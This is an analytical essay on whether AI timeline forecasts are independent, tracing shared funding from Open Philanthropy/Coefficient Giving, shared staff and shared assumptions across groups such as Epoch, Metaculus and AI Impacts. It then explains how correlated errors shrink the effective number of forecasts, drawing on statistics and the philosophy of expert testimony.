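# How independent are AI timeline forecasts? Shared funders, authors and assumptions in the models and their reviews

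## Who makes AI timeline forecasts, and what the complaint is

An AI timeline is a forecast of when some very advanced form of artificial intelligence will arrive. Forecasters usually give a probability distribution over years rather than a single date, such as a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Most of the published models behind these forecasts, and most of the reviews that combine them, come from a fairly small group of organizations that share a funder, some staff and a body of writing. Critics have asked whether ten forecasts that roughly agree should count as ten pieces of evidence or far fewer.

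### What the forecasts are about

Forecasts repeatedly use two milestones, transformative AI (TAI) and artificial general intelligence (AGI). TAI is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Neither has an agreed test, so each forecaster picks one. Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with strong records in prediction contests, counted AGI as having arrived once a system passes an "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges try in good faith to identify the machine. The machine competes against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who can consult experts. Four months earlier, Samotsvety (2022) had answered a question about AGI using a looser economic definition from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. That definition was AI that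 transforms the world about as much as cheap, complete substitutes for human labor would.

The wording of a question alone can change the answer by decades. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It also asks when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The two events should happen close together, but *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a Convergence Analysis review with figures running to early 2024, points out that the median answers were more than 60 years apart in all three AI Impacts surveys. Definitions may therefore partly explain why two forecasts are ten years apart, or why they give the same year.

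Forecasts also differ in method. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in machine learning, distinguished model-based from judgment-based forecasts in its literature review of timelines, published around January 2023. A model-based forecast is the output of an explicit model with stated inputs. The best-known example, the "biological anchors" model, estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when somebody could afford that much. A judgment-based forecast is what a person or group believes after weighing everything they know, including models. If a forecaster reads the biological anchors report and moves towards its answer, the resulting judgment is not a second, independent estimate.

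Epoch's review is a synthesis, a document that summarizes several timelines and often merges them into one. It covered five models and five judgments, which Epoch's staff weighted by how trustworthy they found each one. The weighted averages had medians of 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments. Epoch warned readers to treat these results with great caution, since the model average in particular depends on the weights and even more on the method of averaging.

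### The organizations

Open Philanthropy connects most of the other organizations. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion across all causes and had worked on AI safety since 2015.

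Open Philanthropy also makes forecasts, which is unusual for a funder, and has published on AI timelines since 2016. Ajeya Cotra, a staff member, wrote the 2020 biological anchors report, which gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI (TAI). Her colleague Tom Davidson wrote a report on "semi-informative priors", which estimates the chance of success from little more than how long people have been trying and how much effort they have put in. That method implies that TAI is more likely than not to arrive after 2100. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, gave a personal estimate in 2021 of about 50% by 2060. In 2022, Cotra revised her own estimate to 50% by 2040.

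In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and the last survey drew 2,778 responses. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts, which anyone can submit. Many other writers quote the continually updated public forecasts from its AGI questions. Samotsvety started as a team in a forecasting competition and produced group forecasts on AGI in September 2022 and January 2023. Its main founders were Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland.

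Epoch started in April 2022 and had 13 staff within a year. It has since supplied much of the data on computing power and algorithms that other forecasters use in their models. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran a tournament in 2022. The participants, 89 superforecasters (people with proven accuracy on short-range questions) and 80 specialists, estimated the chances of various catastrophes and of AGI. The institute later set up a panel of AI experts.

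METR mainly tests what AI agents can do on a computer, and forecasters extrapolate from the results. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluations project, according to Longterm Wiki. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the arrival of AGI, in April 2025 and has since built a quantitative timelines model. The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, a long-standing Open Philanthropy grantee, reviews the forecasts for general readers who are deciding what to work on.

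People move between these groups and ask each other for help. Cotra now works at METR. Lifland, of Samotsvety, is a research lead at the AI Futures Project. Samotsvety made its January 2023 forecast because "our colleagues at Epoch", as the team put it, wanted an update for the literature review. Epoch then gave that forecast the highest weight of any judgment-based forecast it covered, and thanked Yagudin for comments on the draft. Readers who see that Epoch and Samotsvety broadly agree should know that the two were in touch, though none of this is improper and small research fields generally work this way.

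### Who paid for the work

Open Philanthropy recommends grants and Good Ventures has usually paid them, so the same grant often appears in two or three public records and is easy to count more than once. Epoch is one example.

Open Philanthropy first funded Epoch in June 2022, two months after Epoch started, with a grant of $1.96 million (*Epoch — General Support (2022)*). It then gave $188,558 for Epoch's AI-related "worldview investigations", which Epoch dates to February 2023, and $6.92 million in April 2023. The three grants total $9.07 million in roughly Epoch's first year. The April grant was larger than the $6.07 million Epoch had publicly appealed for to cover two years. When Epoch made that appeal, the only funding it named was the original $1.96 million.

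Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists six more grants: $4.13 million, $8.5 million in April 2025, $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centers, $22.7 million in October 2026, $70,000 for repairs to a mathematics benchmark, and $600,000 for computing. That page and an older one, Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, date the $4.13 million grant to April 2024, while Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives February 2025. These are almost certainly the same grant, because the amounts match to the dollar ($4,132,488) and Good Ventures describes the grant as following the support of April 2023, with nothing in between.

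Counting each grant once, the total is $25.1 million up to July 2026, or $47.8 million with the October award. The second total is less certain because the October award may replace money that Coefficient Giving had already promised. Other donors whose amounts Epoch lists gave about $2.2 million in total. Including the October award, Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 95% of Epoch's itemized donations. Epoch has also earned income from contract work for AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, and it keeps part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks. A critic might care about these ties just as much as the donations.

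The Forecasting Research Institute received the second-largest amount. Good Ventures lists two three-year grants to it, one of $6.3 million in December 2022 (*Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*) and one of $10.08 million in February 2025 (*Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*). Open Philanthropy also gave $1.07 million for the panel of AI experts and $358,850 for work on "tripwire" evaluations, which are tests meant to signal that AI has reached a worrying capability. After the 2022 tournament, it awarded the Institute a $75,000 prize for the write-up.

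Metaculus received an early grant in July 2019, then three large ones for its platform: $5.5 million in May 2022 (Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development*), $3 million in April 2023 (Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)*) and $2.75 million in April 2024 (Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*). Part of the stated reason for the 2022 grant was that better forecasts would help Open Philanthropy and its grantees plan, so the funder also uses the forecasts.

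AI Impacts has received much less. Open Philanthropy gave it $32,000 in 2016, and Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* lists $50,000 in 2020, $364,893 in June 2022 and $620,000 in 2023. A separate $345,000 from Open Philanthropy went to an expert survey. These grants add up to $1.41 million, but the true total is probably about $100,000 higher. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI Impacts (Organisation)* credits Open Philanthropy with over $180,000 by July 2022, which is about $100,000 more than the 2016 and 2020 grants combined but too little to include the June 2022 grant. The same entry credits over $450,000 to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder of AI safety work, so the fund was the larger backer in the early years. AI Impacts names both among its supporters.

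| Organization | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving grants on record |
|---|---|
| Epoch | $25.1 million to July 2026, then $22.7 million in October 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | About $18 million since December 2022 |
| Metaculus | $11.25 million in 2022–2024, plus the 2019 grant |
| AI Impacts | At least $1.4 million since 2016 |

Most of this money paid for software, data and research on forecasting methods rather than for timelines specifically. The grant records don't show what share funded work that produced a date for AGI.

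Samotsvety has an indirect link to Open Philanthropy. Its two posts on AGI mention requests for forecasts but no grants. However, Lifland also co-founded Sage, a maker of forecasting software that received $550,000 from Open Philanthropy.

Two of the most influential organizations do not fit the pattern. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors based at TED, the conference organization, which METR calls its first institutional-scale funding. METR's long list of named supporters does not include Coefficient Giving, but it includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, a donor advisory that Coefficient Giving supported early on. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has listed among the conflicting incentives the organization still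 faces.

The AI Futures Project is also funded mainly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. In September 2025 it reported $1.44 million from that fund and $3.05 million from private donors (AI Futures Project, 2025). A complaint only about Open Philanthropy's money would therefore largely not apply to METR or the AI Futures Project, but both are also connected through people, with Cotra at METR and Lifland at the AI Futures Project. In this report, "the network" therefore means the organizations that wrote, funded or reviewed these timelines and are connected by Open Philanthropy's grants *or* by shared staff and authors.

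### The complaint

Put as an argument, the complaint runs like this:

1. Most of the published models of AI timelines, and most of the reviews that combine them, come from the network.
2. The members of the network share funders, authors and assumptions.
3. This sharing correlates their errors: when one forecast is wrong, the others tend to be wrong in the same direction.
4. Agreement among forecasts with correlated errors is weak evidence.
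5. Disagreement inside the network and criticism from outside did not break the correlation.

Therefore the syntheses deserve less weight than their number of sources suggests.

The conclusion is only about how many of the forecasts to count as independent. It doesn't imply that anyone acted in bad faith, and every forecast in the network may still be sensible.

The weakest step in the complaint seems to be the one from shared backgrounds to shared errors, since forecasters with a common funder can still reach different answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median superforecaster gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares that with Samotsvety's 31% for AGI by the same year. The definitions differ, but hardly by enough to explain so large a gap. The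 example is limited, however, because the Institute received its large grants after those forecasts. Shared assumptions are a more plausible source of shared errors than shared money, because a mistaken figure for the growth of computing power, for example, will bias every model that uses it in the same direction, whoever funded the model.

People in and around the network have worried about this too. Samotsvety's forecasters wrote in 2023 that they had discussed how much to worry about selection effects in the arguments they hear. Convergence Analysis noticed that most recent median forecasts fell 10 to 40 years ahead, a narrow range given that some experts think in terms of centuries, and offered two unflattering explanations. One is an information cascade, where each forecaster partly copies earlier ones, so later forecasts add little. The other is "Platt's Law", the observation that people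 have been putting advanced AI about 30 years away for decades. Convergence Analysis conceded that it is extremely hard to tell which forecasts are copies, and it did not think that either explanation seriously undermined its findings.

Critics who accept something like this argument draw opposite conclusions from it. Some think the dates are too early. On their account, people who already worried about AI read the same essays, took grants from a foundation that shared their worry, and persuaded one another that the decisive years were close. The economist Robin Hanson holds that timelines could run to centuries and thinks the current boom closely resembles earlier ones that faded. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has argued that belief in short timelines rests on a few recurring fallacies, such as treating success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Neither argument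 depends on who funded whom, but a close-knit group would be slow to notice such mistakes.

Others think the dates were too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, used Platt's Law to criticize the biological anchors report, whose median fell about 30 years after its publication. In 2023 he said that AGI might be three or fifteen years away, but that he was not really seeing fifty. On this account, the network settled on a date around the middle of the century, which sounded serious but not alarming, and was then too slow to abandon it.

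The revisions of the early 2020s lend this second charge some support. Cotra's median moved about a decade closer in two years. The Metaculus forecast for AGI went from 2041 to 2031 between February 2023 and February 2024, and the AI Impacts survey median dropped from 2060 to 2047 between its 2022 and 2023 rounds. If the newer forecasts were nearer the truth, the older ones were all too late. But the survey's respondents were conference authors from across the field, most of them presumably with no connection to the network, and they moved in the same direction within a year of ChatGPT's release. News that all the forecasters saw explains at least part of the shift, and the shift does not show that the new dates are right.

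The two charges can start from the same five steps because correlation between forecasts doesn't show the direction of any error. If the forecasts depend on one another, they could all be too early or all be too late. Someone persuaded by the argument has a reason to spread their probabilities over a wider range of years, but would need further evidence to shift them earlier or later.

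## What independence means, and what is lost without it

Two forecasts are independent when their errors are unrelated for a given true outcome. Suppose AGI arrives in 2045 and one forecaster predicted 2035, ten years too early. If knowing about that error gives you no reason to expect that a second forecaster was also early, the two forecasts are independent; otherwise, their errors are correlated. The correlation is 0 when one error doesn't help you predict the other, and 1 when the two errors always rise and fall together. It can also be negative, but that is rare among people studying the same question.

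The philosopher Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, calls two beliefs about a claim completely independent if learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, whether we suppose the claim is true or false. The definition holds the truth fixed because accuracy alone makes people agree. Barnett imagines two students who each answer five out of six logic problems correctly. They will give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time, even if they work separately. Any agreement beyond what their accuracy produces comes from something else.

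### Separate people, shared errors

Ten newspapers report that a minister is about to resign. They have different owners and their editors have never met, but all ten took the story from the same news agency. If the agency is wrong, all ten are wrong, so reading more than one of them gives no further evidence that the minister will resign.

Suppose two rival laboratories weigh the same sample on the same model of balance, which reads 2% heavy. Their results will agree and both will be too high, even though the laboratories have different funders, compete for the same prizes and want to find each other's mistakes.

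Two friends share a flat and talk every day. Each measures the living room with their own tape and writes the number down before they compare. Their errors are almost unrelated, even though the friends are far closer to each other than the editors or the laboratories are.

Separate employers, separate funders and a lack of contact don't guarantee independence, and friendship doesn't rule it out. These factors matter only if they affect where forecasters' errors come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are statistically independent just because the voters don't influence one another. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses, so if the main witness lied, they will probably all be wrong. They also share a language, concepts and perhaps an overheated courtroom, any of which can push several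 of them in the same direction.

Experts have even more in common than jurors. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* models each expert as taking a weighted average of some indicators and adding a little random error. Experts agree more when they weight the indicators alike and when the indicators themselves move together, and the second factor turned out to be especially important. If two experts make no errors and each relies on a single, different indicator, their forecasts will still be correlated exactly as much as the indicators are. Low correlation isn't always a good sign, because careless forecasters make more random errors, which also lower it.

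Disagreement is a poor test of independence too. Suppose five forecasters predict AGI in 2040, 2045, 2050, 2055 and 2060, and it arrives in 2030. Their forecasts span 20 years, but all of them are too late, by 20 years on average. Comparing the forecasts with each other couldn't have revealed this, because a comparison shows only how the errors differ, not what they have in common. Disagreement within the network is therefore good evidence that its members didn't copy each other's answers, but much weaker evidence that they didn't share a mistake.

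### The effective number of forecasts

We can use a little algebra to work out how much harm a shared error does. Take n equally accurate forecasts, and let v be the variance of each one's error, which is its average squared size. Assume that every pair of forecasts has the same error correlation, r, and that you have no idea beforehand whether the forecasts will turn out early or late.

Now average the forecasts. The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring that sum produces n × n products. In n of them an error meets itself, and each contributes v. In the other n(n − 1) an error meets somebody else's, and each contributes r × v. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average's error:

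v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

A set of m fully independent forecasts of the same quality would have an average with variance v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of forecasts:

**n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

Broomell and Budescu credit this formula to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Ten forecasts with r = 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and ten with r = 0.2 are worth about 3.6.

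| Forecasts | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

As the bottom row shows, the effective number can never exceed 1/r, however many forecasts you collect. You can think of each forecast's error as having a part shared with the others and a part specific to that forecast, where r is the shared part's fraction of the variance. Averaging cancels the specific parts but leaves the shared part unchanged.

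Correlated errors can greatly reduce the confidence that an average of forecasts deserves. If you treated ten forecasts as independent, each with a typical error of 20 years, you would expect their average to be off by about 6 years. If their errors had a correlation of r = 0.5, the average would typically be off by about 15 years.

The formula also shows that another member of a correlated group adds little. At r = 0.5, going from ten forecasts to eleven raises the effective number from 1.82 to 1.83. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, describe the extra information from a correlated expert as usually very small. An equally accurate outsider, with errors unrelated to the group's, would raise the effective number by 1. If the forecasts were weighted properly, even an outsider whose typical error was eight times as large would add about as much as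 the eleventh insider. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* finds that when a team combines different types of forecaster, the most accurate type should be in the majority if the team is small, but in a large team the type whose members have the least error in common should dominate, even if another type is more accurate.

Reviews often give some forecasts more weight than others, and the formula needs a small change to allow for that. Let the weights add up to 1, and let S be the sum of their squares. The same algebra then gives

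**1 / (S + r(1 − S))**

With equal weights, S is 1/n and this reduces to the earlier formula. Suppose a review gives five forecasts weights of 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Then S is 0.28, so even fully independent forecasts would count as 3.6, because two of them carry 70% of the weight. With r = 0.5, the five would count as 1.6. Anyone who knows the weights in a published review can run the same calculation on it.

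Real forecasts differ in accuracy and in how strongly they correlate with one another. For a simple average of equally accurate forecasts, the formula is still exact if r is the average correlation between pairs. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, show that, under very weak conditions, the equal-correlation model reproduces how a simple average improves as forecasters are added. For AI timelines, the bigger difficulty is estimating r at all.

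### Counting the same evidence twice

Dependence is even more harmful when people treat forecasts as separate pieces of evidence and update on each in turn. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating, you multiply the odds you gave a claim beforehand by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance of hearing a report if the claim is true divided by the chance of hearing it if the claim is false.

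Say you start 20% confident that AGI will arrive by 2040, which is odds of 1 to 4. A forecaster tells you that it will, and you think this forecaster is twice as likely to say so if it's true than if it's false. Your odds become 2 to 4, or 33%. If five forecasters like this one independently tell you the same thing, you double the odds five times and reach 32 to 4, or 89%. But if four of the five took their view from the other one, you have only one piece of evidence, so you should double the odds once and stay at 33%.

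Suppose one forecaster has said "by 2040" and a second agrees. How much evidence the second adds depends on how much more likely they were to agree if the first is right than if the first is wrong. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used this ratio to work out what agreement among experts is worth. A blind follower agrees with the leader in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the follower adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 for someone who adopts the leader's view 80% of the time, regardless of whether it's right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

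Agreement from someone who copied an answer after checking it can add considerable evidence, though less than a fresh attempt would. In one of Barnett's examples, Beth answers a logic problem and Chad copies her, but only after checking her work, which gives him a 50% chance of finding and fixing any mistake. Suppose Beth is right five times in six and you start with no opinion. Her answer alone gives odds of 5 to 1, or 83%, that it is correct. Chad is twice as likely to agree after checking if she is right as if she is wrong, so his agreement raises the odds to 10 to 1, or 91%. If he were as reliable as Beth and had reached the same answer by solving the problem himself, the odds would be 25 to 1, or 96%.

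Forecasters who share some of their data are somewhere in between. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) analyzes this problem in general form. As a simple case, suppose two people each estimate a quantity from ten measurements, five of which they share. Together they have 15 measurements, but averaging their two estimates gives the five shared measurements twice the weight of the others, so the result is only as precise as an average of about 13.

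Averaging probability distributions is safer than multiplying likelihood ratios, because the average of ten copies of a distribution is no narrower than the original. But copies can still distort the balance between views. Averaging nine near-copies with one independent forecast gives the copies 90% of the weight, although together they may contain no more evidence than the independent forecast. A synthesis of timelines can have this problem even if its final range of years looks suitably wide.

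### Do extra believers count for anything?

Philosophers have debated how far this reasoning goes. Goldman argued mainly that an outsider who can't judge the arguments shouldn't side with a group of experts just because it is larger, since a smaller group that is more reliable and more independent can outweigh it. He gave the examples of gurus whose disciples believe whatever they are told, and rumors, which don't become more credible when a fourth person repeats them. But he allowed that because scientists often criticize one another, an outsider may reasonably presume that they are at least partly independent.

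Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that we should treat experts as independent until we have reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field very often pick up ideas from a common third person, even if they never influence each other directly. Outsiders know that this is common. Goldman seems right about small fields such as AI forecasting, where it would be odd to assume that people hadn't read the best-known report on their subject.

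David Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general, that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that the guru and rumor examples aren't convincing. Jennifer Lackey made a more detailed objection in 2013, which Barnett sets out before answering. She distinguished two ways of relying on a source. Someone who relies on a source autonomously has thought about whether it is reliable and has watched for signs of error. Their agreement is informative because they might not have agreed. Someone who merely parrots the source adds nothing, but Lackey thought this was because parroting is irrational, so we wouldn't regard the parrot as the source's equal anyway. On her view, we never need a special rule that discounts dependent opinions.

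Barnett replies with an invented case about chickens. Dawn judges a chick's sex by its head movements and is right 90% of the time. Millions of other people judge by the way it struts and are also right 90% of the time. Nobody can misapply either method. Dawn says that a certain chick is female, and the millions say it is male. The millions are perfectly rational, and each may have discovered the method alone. Even so, you should be only about 50% confident that the chick is male, because once you know what one user of the strutting method thinks, you know what all of them think.

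This seems to me the decisive case against Lackey's stronger claim, though it leaves much of her point about critical reliance standing.

Barnett's test is whether you could have predicted the agreement in advance. If you could have been certain of it, the extra opinions add nothing, whether the cause was copying or a common method. The test suits model-based forecasts well because two teams that have never heard of each other will get the same date if they use the same equation and the same figures.

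Another of Barnett's examples applies to reviews of forecasts. Dawn asks three reliable friends to answer a problem and adopts the most popular answer. She may well be the most reliable of the four, but if you already know what her friends said, you learn nothing new from her answer. Similarly, a good synthesis may be the best single forecast to read and still add nothing for a reader who has already counted the forecasts that went into it.

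### How good can a crowd get?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved what is now called the jury theorem. If every voter is more likely than not to be right on a yes-or-no question, and each is right or wrong independently of the others, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Taken at face value, the theorem would make the majority view of a large group of forecasters almost always right on such questions.

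*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) explains that people's opinions usually aren't independent, because they have common causes besides the truth, such as evidence that everybody has seen. To make the opinions independent, you have to hold fixed all of these causes as well as the truth. But then you can no longer assume that each person is probably right, because the common evidence is sometimes misleading. If a pregnancy test gives a rare false negative, for example, a whole team of doctors relying on it will be wrong about the patient.

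Their own theorem divides problems into easy ones, where each person has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and hard ones, where each has an equally strong tendency to be wrong. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the proportion of problems that are easy. Suppose people are right 70% of the time on easy problems and 30% of the time on hard ones, and that 80% of problems are easy. One person is right 62% of the time. The majority of a very large group is right almost 80% of the time, and adding people can't raise that above 80%. If only 40% of problems were easy, the majority would do worse than one person, because it would be right about 40% of the time and one person would be right 46% of the time.

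The date of AGI is a single forecasting problem. If the evidence that everyone relies on is misleading, adding forecasters will only make the wrong answer seem better supported.

### Agreeing for good reasons and for bad ones

Agreement is not in itself suspicious. Astronomers agree about the date of the next eclipse because they have all seen the same strong evidence, and this does no harm as long as you count that evidence once, not once for each astronomer. The harmful case is when everyone has made the same mistake, like the laboratories with the bad balance. An outsider can't tell the two cases apart from the agreement alone, because in both a number of competent people report about the same answer.

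Researchers can detect a shared mistake by checking a result that the mistake would change. The laboratories, for example, could weigh an object whose mass they already know. The nearest equivalent for a timeline model is to check what it implies about the next year or two, such as how much companies will spend on computing or how well AI systems will do on a given test. If several models miss in the same direction, they probably share a fault. Accurate predictions are some reassurance, although a model can be right about spending and wrong about how much computing AGI requires.

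One way to check for a shared error is to find people who have seen the same evidence but use another method, and ask whether they reach similar dates. Another is to replace a shared assumption in each model with a reasonable alternative. If all the dates then move by 20 years, the models agreed mostly because they shared that assumption, and it needs checking.

Goldman suggests looking at how people came to their beliefs. A second expert's agreement is worth something if that expert would have noticed an error by the first. The second expert can do this by using separate evidence, or by hearing the first one's reasons, thinking of objections the first had missed, and finding answers to them. Agreement within the network would therefore be more credible if there were records of forecasters catching errors in each other's models, and less credible if there were records of them adopting each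 other's dates without checking.

Even when forecasts converge for harmless reasons, their errors remain correlated, because good evidence can mislead every forecaster and the same surprise can affect them all. A low effective number of forecasts therefore limits how much confidence the group's agreement should give you, but it doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly.

### Fields that can measure it

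Measuring dependence between forecasters properly takes many forecasts that can be compared with outcomes, as in economics. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked economists for quarterly predictions since 1968, with about 40 taking part in recent decades. Diebold and colleagues compared the survey's growth and inflation predictions with what happened. They drew random groups of different sizes, averaged each group's forecasts, and repeated this 30,000 times to see how much larger groups improved accuracy.

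Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five forecasters, and adding more after ten helped little. The average squared error levelled off at about 80% of a single forecaster's for growth and about 60% for inflation. In the equal-correlation model that level equals r, so the whole panel of 40 is equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters for growth and 1.6 for inflation.

The paper links the gap between growth and inflation forecasts to method. Simple extrapolations of recent growth are hard to beat, so growth forecasts cluster together, whereas inflation calls for a wider range of models. The errors that averaging couldn't remove also tended to grow as the economists forecast further ahead, from one quarter to four, while the gain from averaging stayed about the same. AI timeline forecasts extend decades ahead, so shared errors may well make up a larger part of their total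 error, though it's a long way to extrapolate from one-year inflation forecasts.

Broomell and Budescu collected correlations between experts in other fields, which ranged from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In a study of 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who predicted its annual advertising pages, the average correlation was 0.60. Such numbers should be used in the formula with caution, because it requires the correlation between people's errors, and a correlation between their answers also includes the agreement that comes from being right.

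Climate science offers a closer comparison, because its forecasts come from models built on earlier ones. Research centers reuse one another's code, so two models with different names may be largely the same program. Climate scientists have compared the temperatures and rainfall that the models simulate and used the results to draw family trees, where models with common code tend to sit close together. They can then give a group of near-copies less weight than the same number of unrelated models.

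AI timelines lack almost everything that makes this possible. The economists' survey provides more than 200 quarters of predictions with known outcomes, and a climate model produces values for the whole globe that researchers can compare with decades of observations. A timeline model produces one curve for one event that hasn't happened, so researchers have no errors to correlate yet. AGI also has so many definitions that it is hard even to say how far apart two timelines are.

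More data wouldn't solve the problem immediately. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes that simple methods, which ignore differences in skill and correlation, often do well when there is little history to learn from. One explanation is that estimating skill and correlation from a few cases adds errors. A review that calculated precise weights for AI forecasters from a handful of resolved questions might produce a less accurate forecast than a plain average would.

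We have to judge r from the structure of the forecasts: which inputs they share, who read whom, and how far the answers move when a shared input changes. This can only give a range. If r is between 0.2 and 0.5, ten timelines are worth only about two to four independent ones.

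## How far the reviews rest on one network

The complaint's first claim is that most of the published models and reviews come from the network. For the reviews, this is fairly easy to check by looking up who wrote each one, who employed and funded the author, and whose forecasts it used.

Four reviews give a reasonable picture of the past decade, though the list is incomplete (Convergence Analysis wrote another). Luke Muehlhauser wrote *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* for Open Philanthropy in 2015 and updated it in 2016. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* followed in 2021, and Epoch's literature review in January 2023. The latest is Todd's *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (2025), which 80,000 Hours now publishes as *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

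| Review | Author's employer | Open Philanthropy's role as funder | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser, 2015–16 | Open Philanthropy | In-house work | 23 of 52 listed sources are AI Impacts pages |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Open Philanthropy | In-house work | 6 of 9 main pieces are Open Philanthropy analyses |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Epoch | Main donor | Open Philanthropy staff wrote models with 78% of the model weight and forecasts with 29% of the judgment weight |
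| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | 80,000 Hours | Long-standing donor | No Open Philanthropy reports among the five groups of forecasts, but network organizations made or collected four of them |

All four reviews come from the network by author, employer and funder, but their sources are more mixed. Muehlhauser listed no Open Philanthropy reports, Karnofsky and Epoch relied heavily on them, and Todd took no forecasts from them.

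### Open Philanthropy's early reviews

Muehlhauser wrote his review to inform Open Philanthropy's investigation of the risks from advanced AI, and he did no literature search. He had followed the small field of AI forecasting since 2011 and felt he already knew where to find the best recent work. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano had published much of it at AI Impacts, building on earlier work by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, and others. Muehlhauser said he relied heavily on all of this work.

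Muehlhauser also questioned whether the evidence was independent. Surveys of experts and extrapolations of computing power pointed to similar dates, but Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations had been widely known for years, and he thought they might have strongly influenced the experts' answers. Although he relied on a small circle of sources, he wasn't confident in a forecast. He concluded that people knew "very little" about when AI would match typical workers in most professions, and his own 70% range ran from 10 to 120 years away.

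Muehlhauser's companion study, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, sorted 65 published predictions by who made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Together these made up about 70% of the collection. The collection as a whole was not varied, although Kruel's interviewees were varied and included a prize-winning mathematician and a historian.

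Muehlhauser suspected that the lack of variety was partly due to who did the searching. Contractors working with MIRI had assembled the original collection, and Kruel had published most of his interviews on LessWrong, a website that MIRI created. Muehlhauser thought that people from a different circle, such as machine learning researchers, might have found a fairly different set of predictions. If so, the lack of variety reflects the collectors' contacts as much as what people in general believed.

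In May 2016, in Coefficient Giving's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%. He had read Muehlhauser's review but gave more weight to long discussions with three technical advisers: Dario Amodei (who now runs the AI company Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were "close friends" he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. He warned that the three were not a representative sample and that it was risky to rely on them too heavily.

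The advisers and three other researchers had also worked together on a document listing the main unsolved problems in AI. Karnofsky based his 10% partly on that group's views, and its members had spent months discussing the same list, so their estimates probably had a good deal in common. Open Philanthropy also discussed its conclusions with a significant number of other AI researchers, and it reported few signs that its view was clearly unreasonable. Those conversations were confidential and often short, so outsiders can't easily judge how thoroughly they tested the conclusions.

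### Karnofsky's nine pieces

By 2021, Open Philanthropy had published long reports on many of these questions. Karnofsky used them to estimate a chance of more than 10% for transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His summary table links to nine in-depth pieces, and six of them are Open Philanthropy analyses:

- the biological anchors report
- a study of how much computation the brain does
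- the semi-informative priors report
- Tom Davidson's report on explosive economic growth, which Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* also lists
- a projection of the long-run path of the world economy
- Muehlhauser's study of past forecasts

The other three are an AI Impacts survey and two essays on whether any given century is likely to be the most important one.

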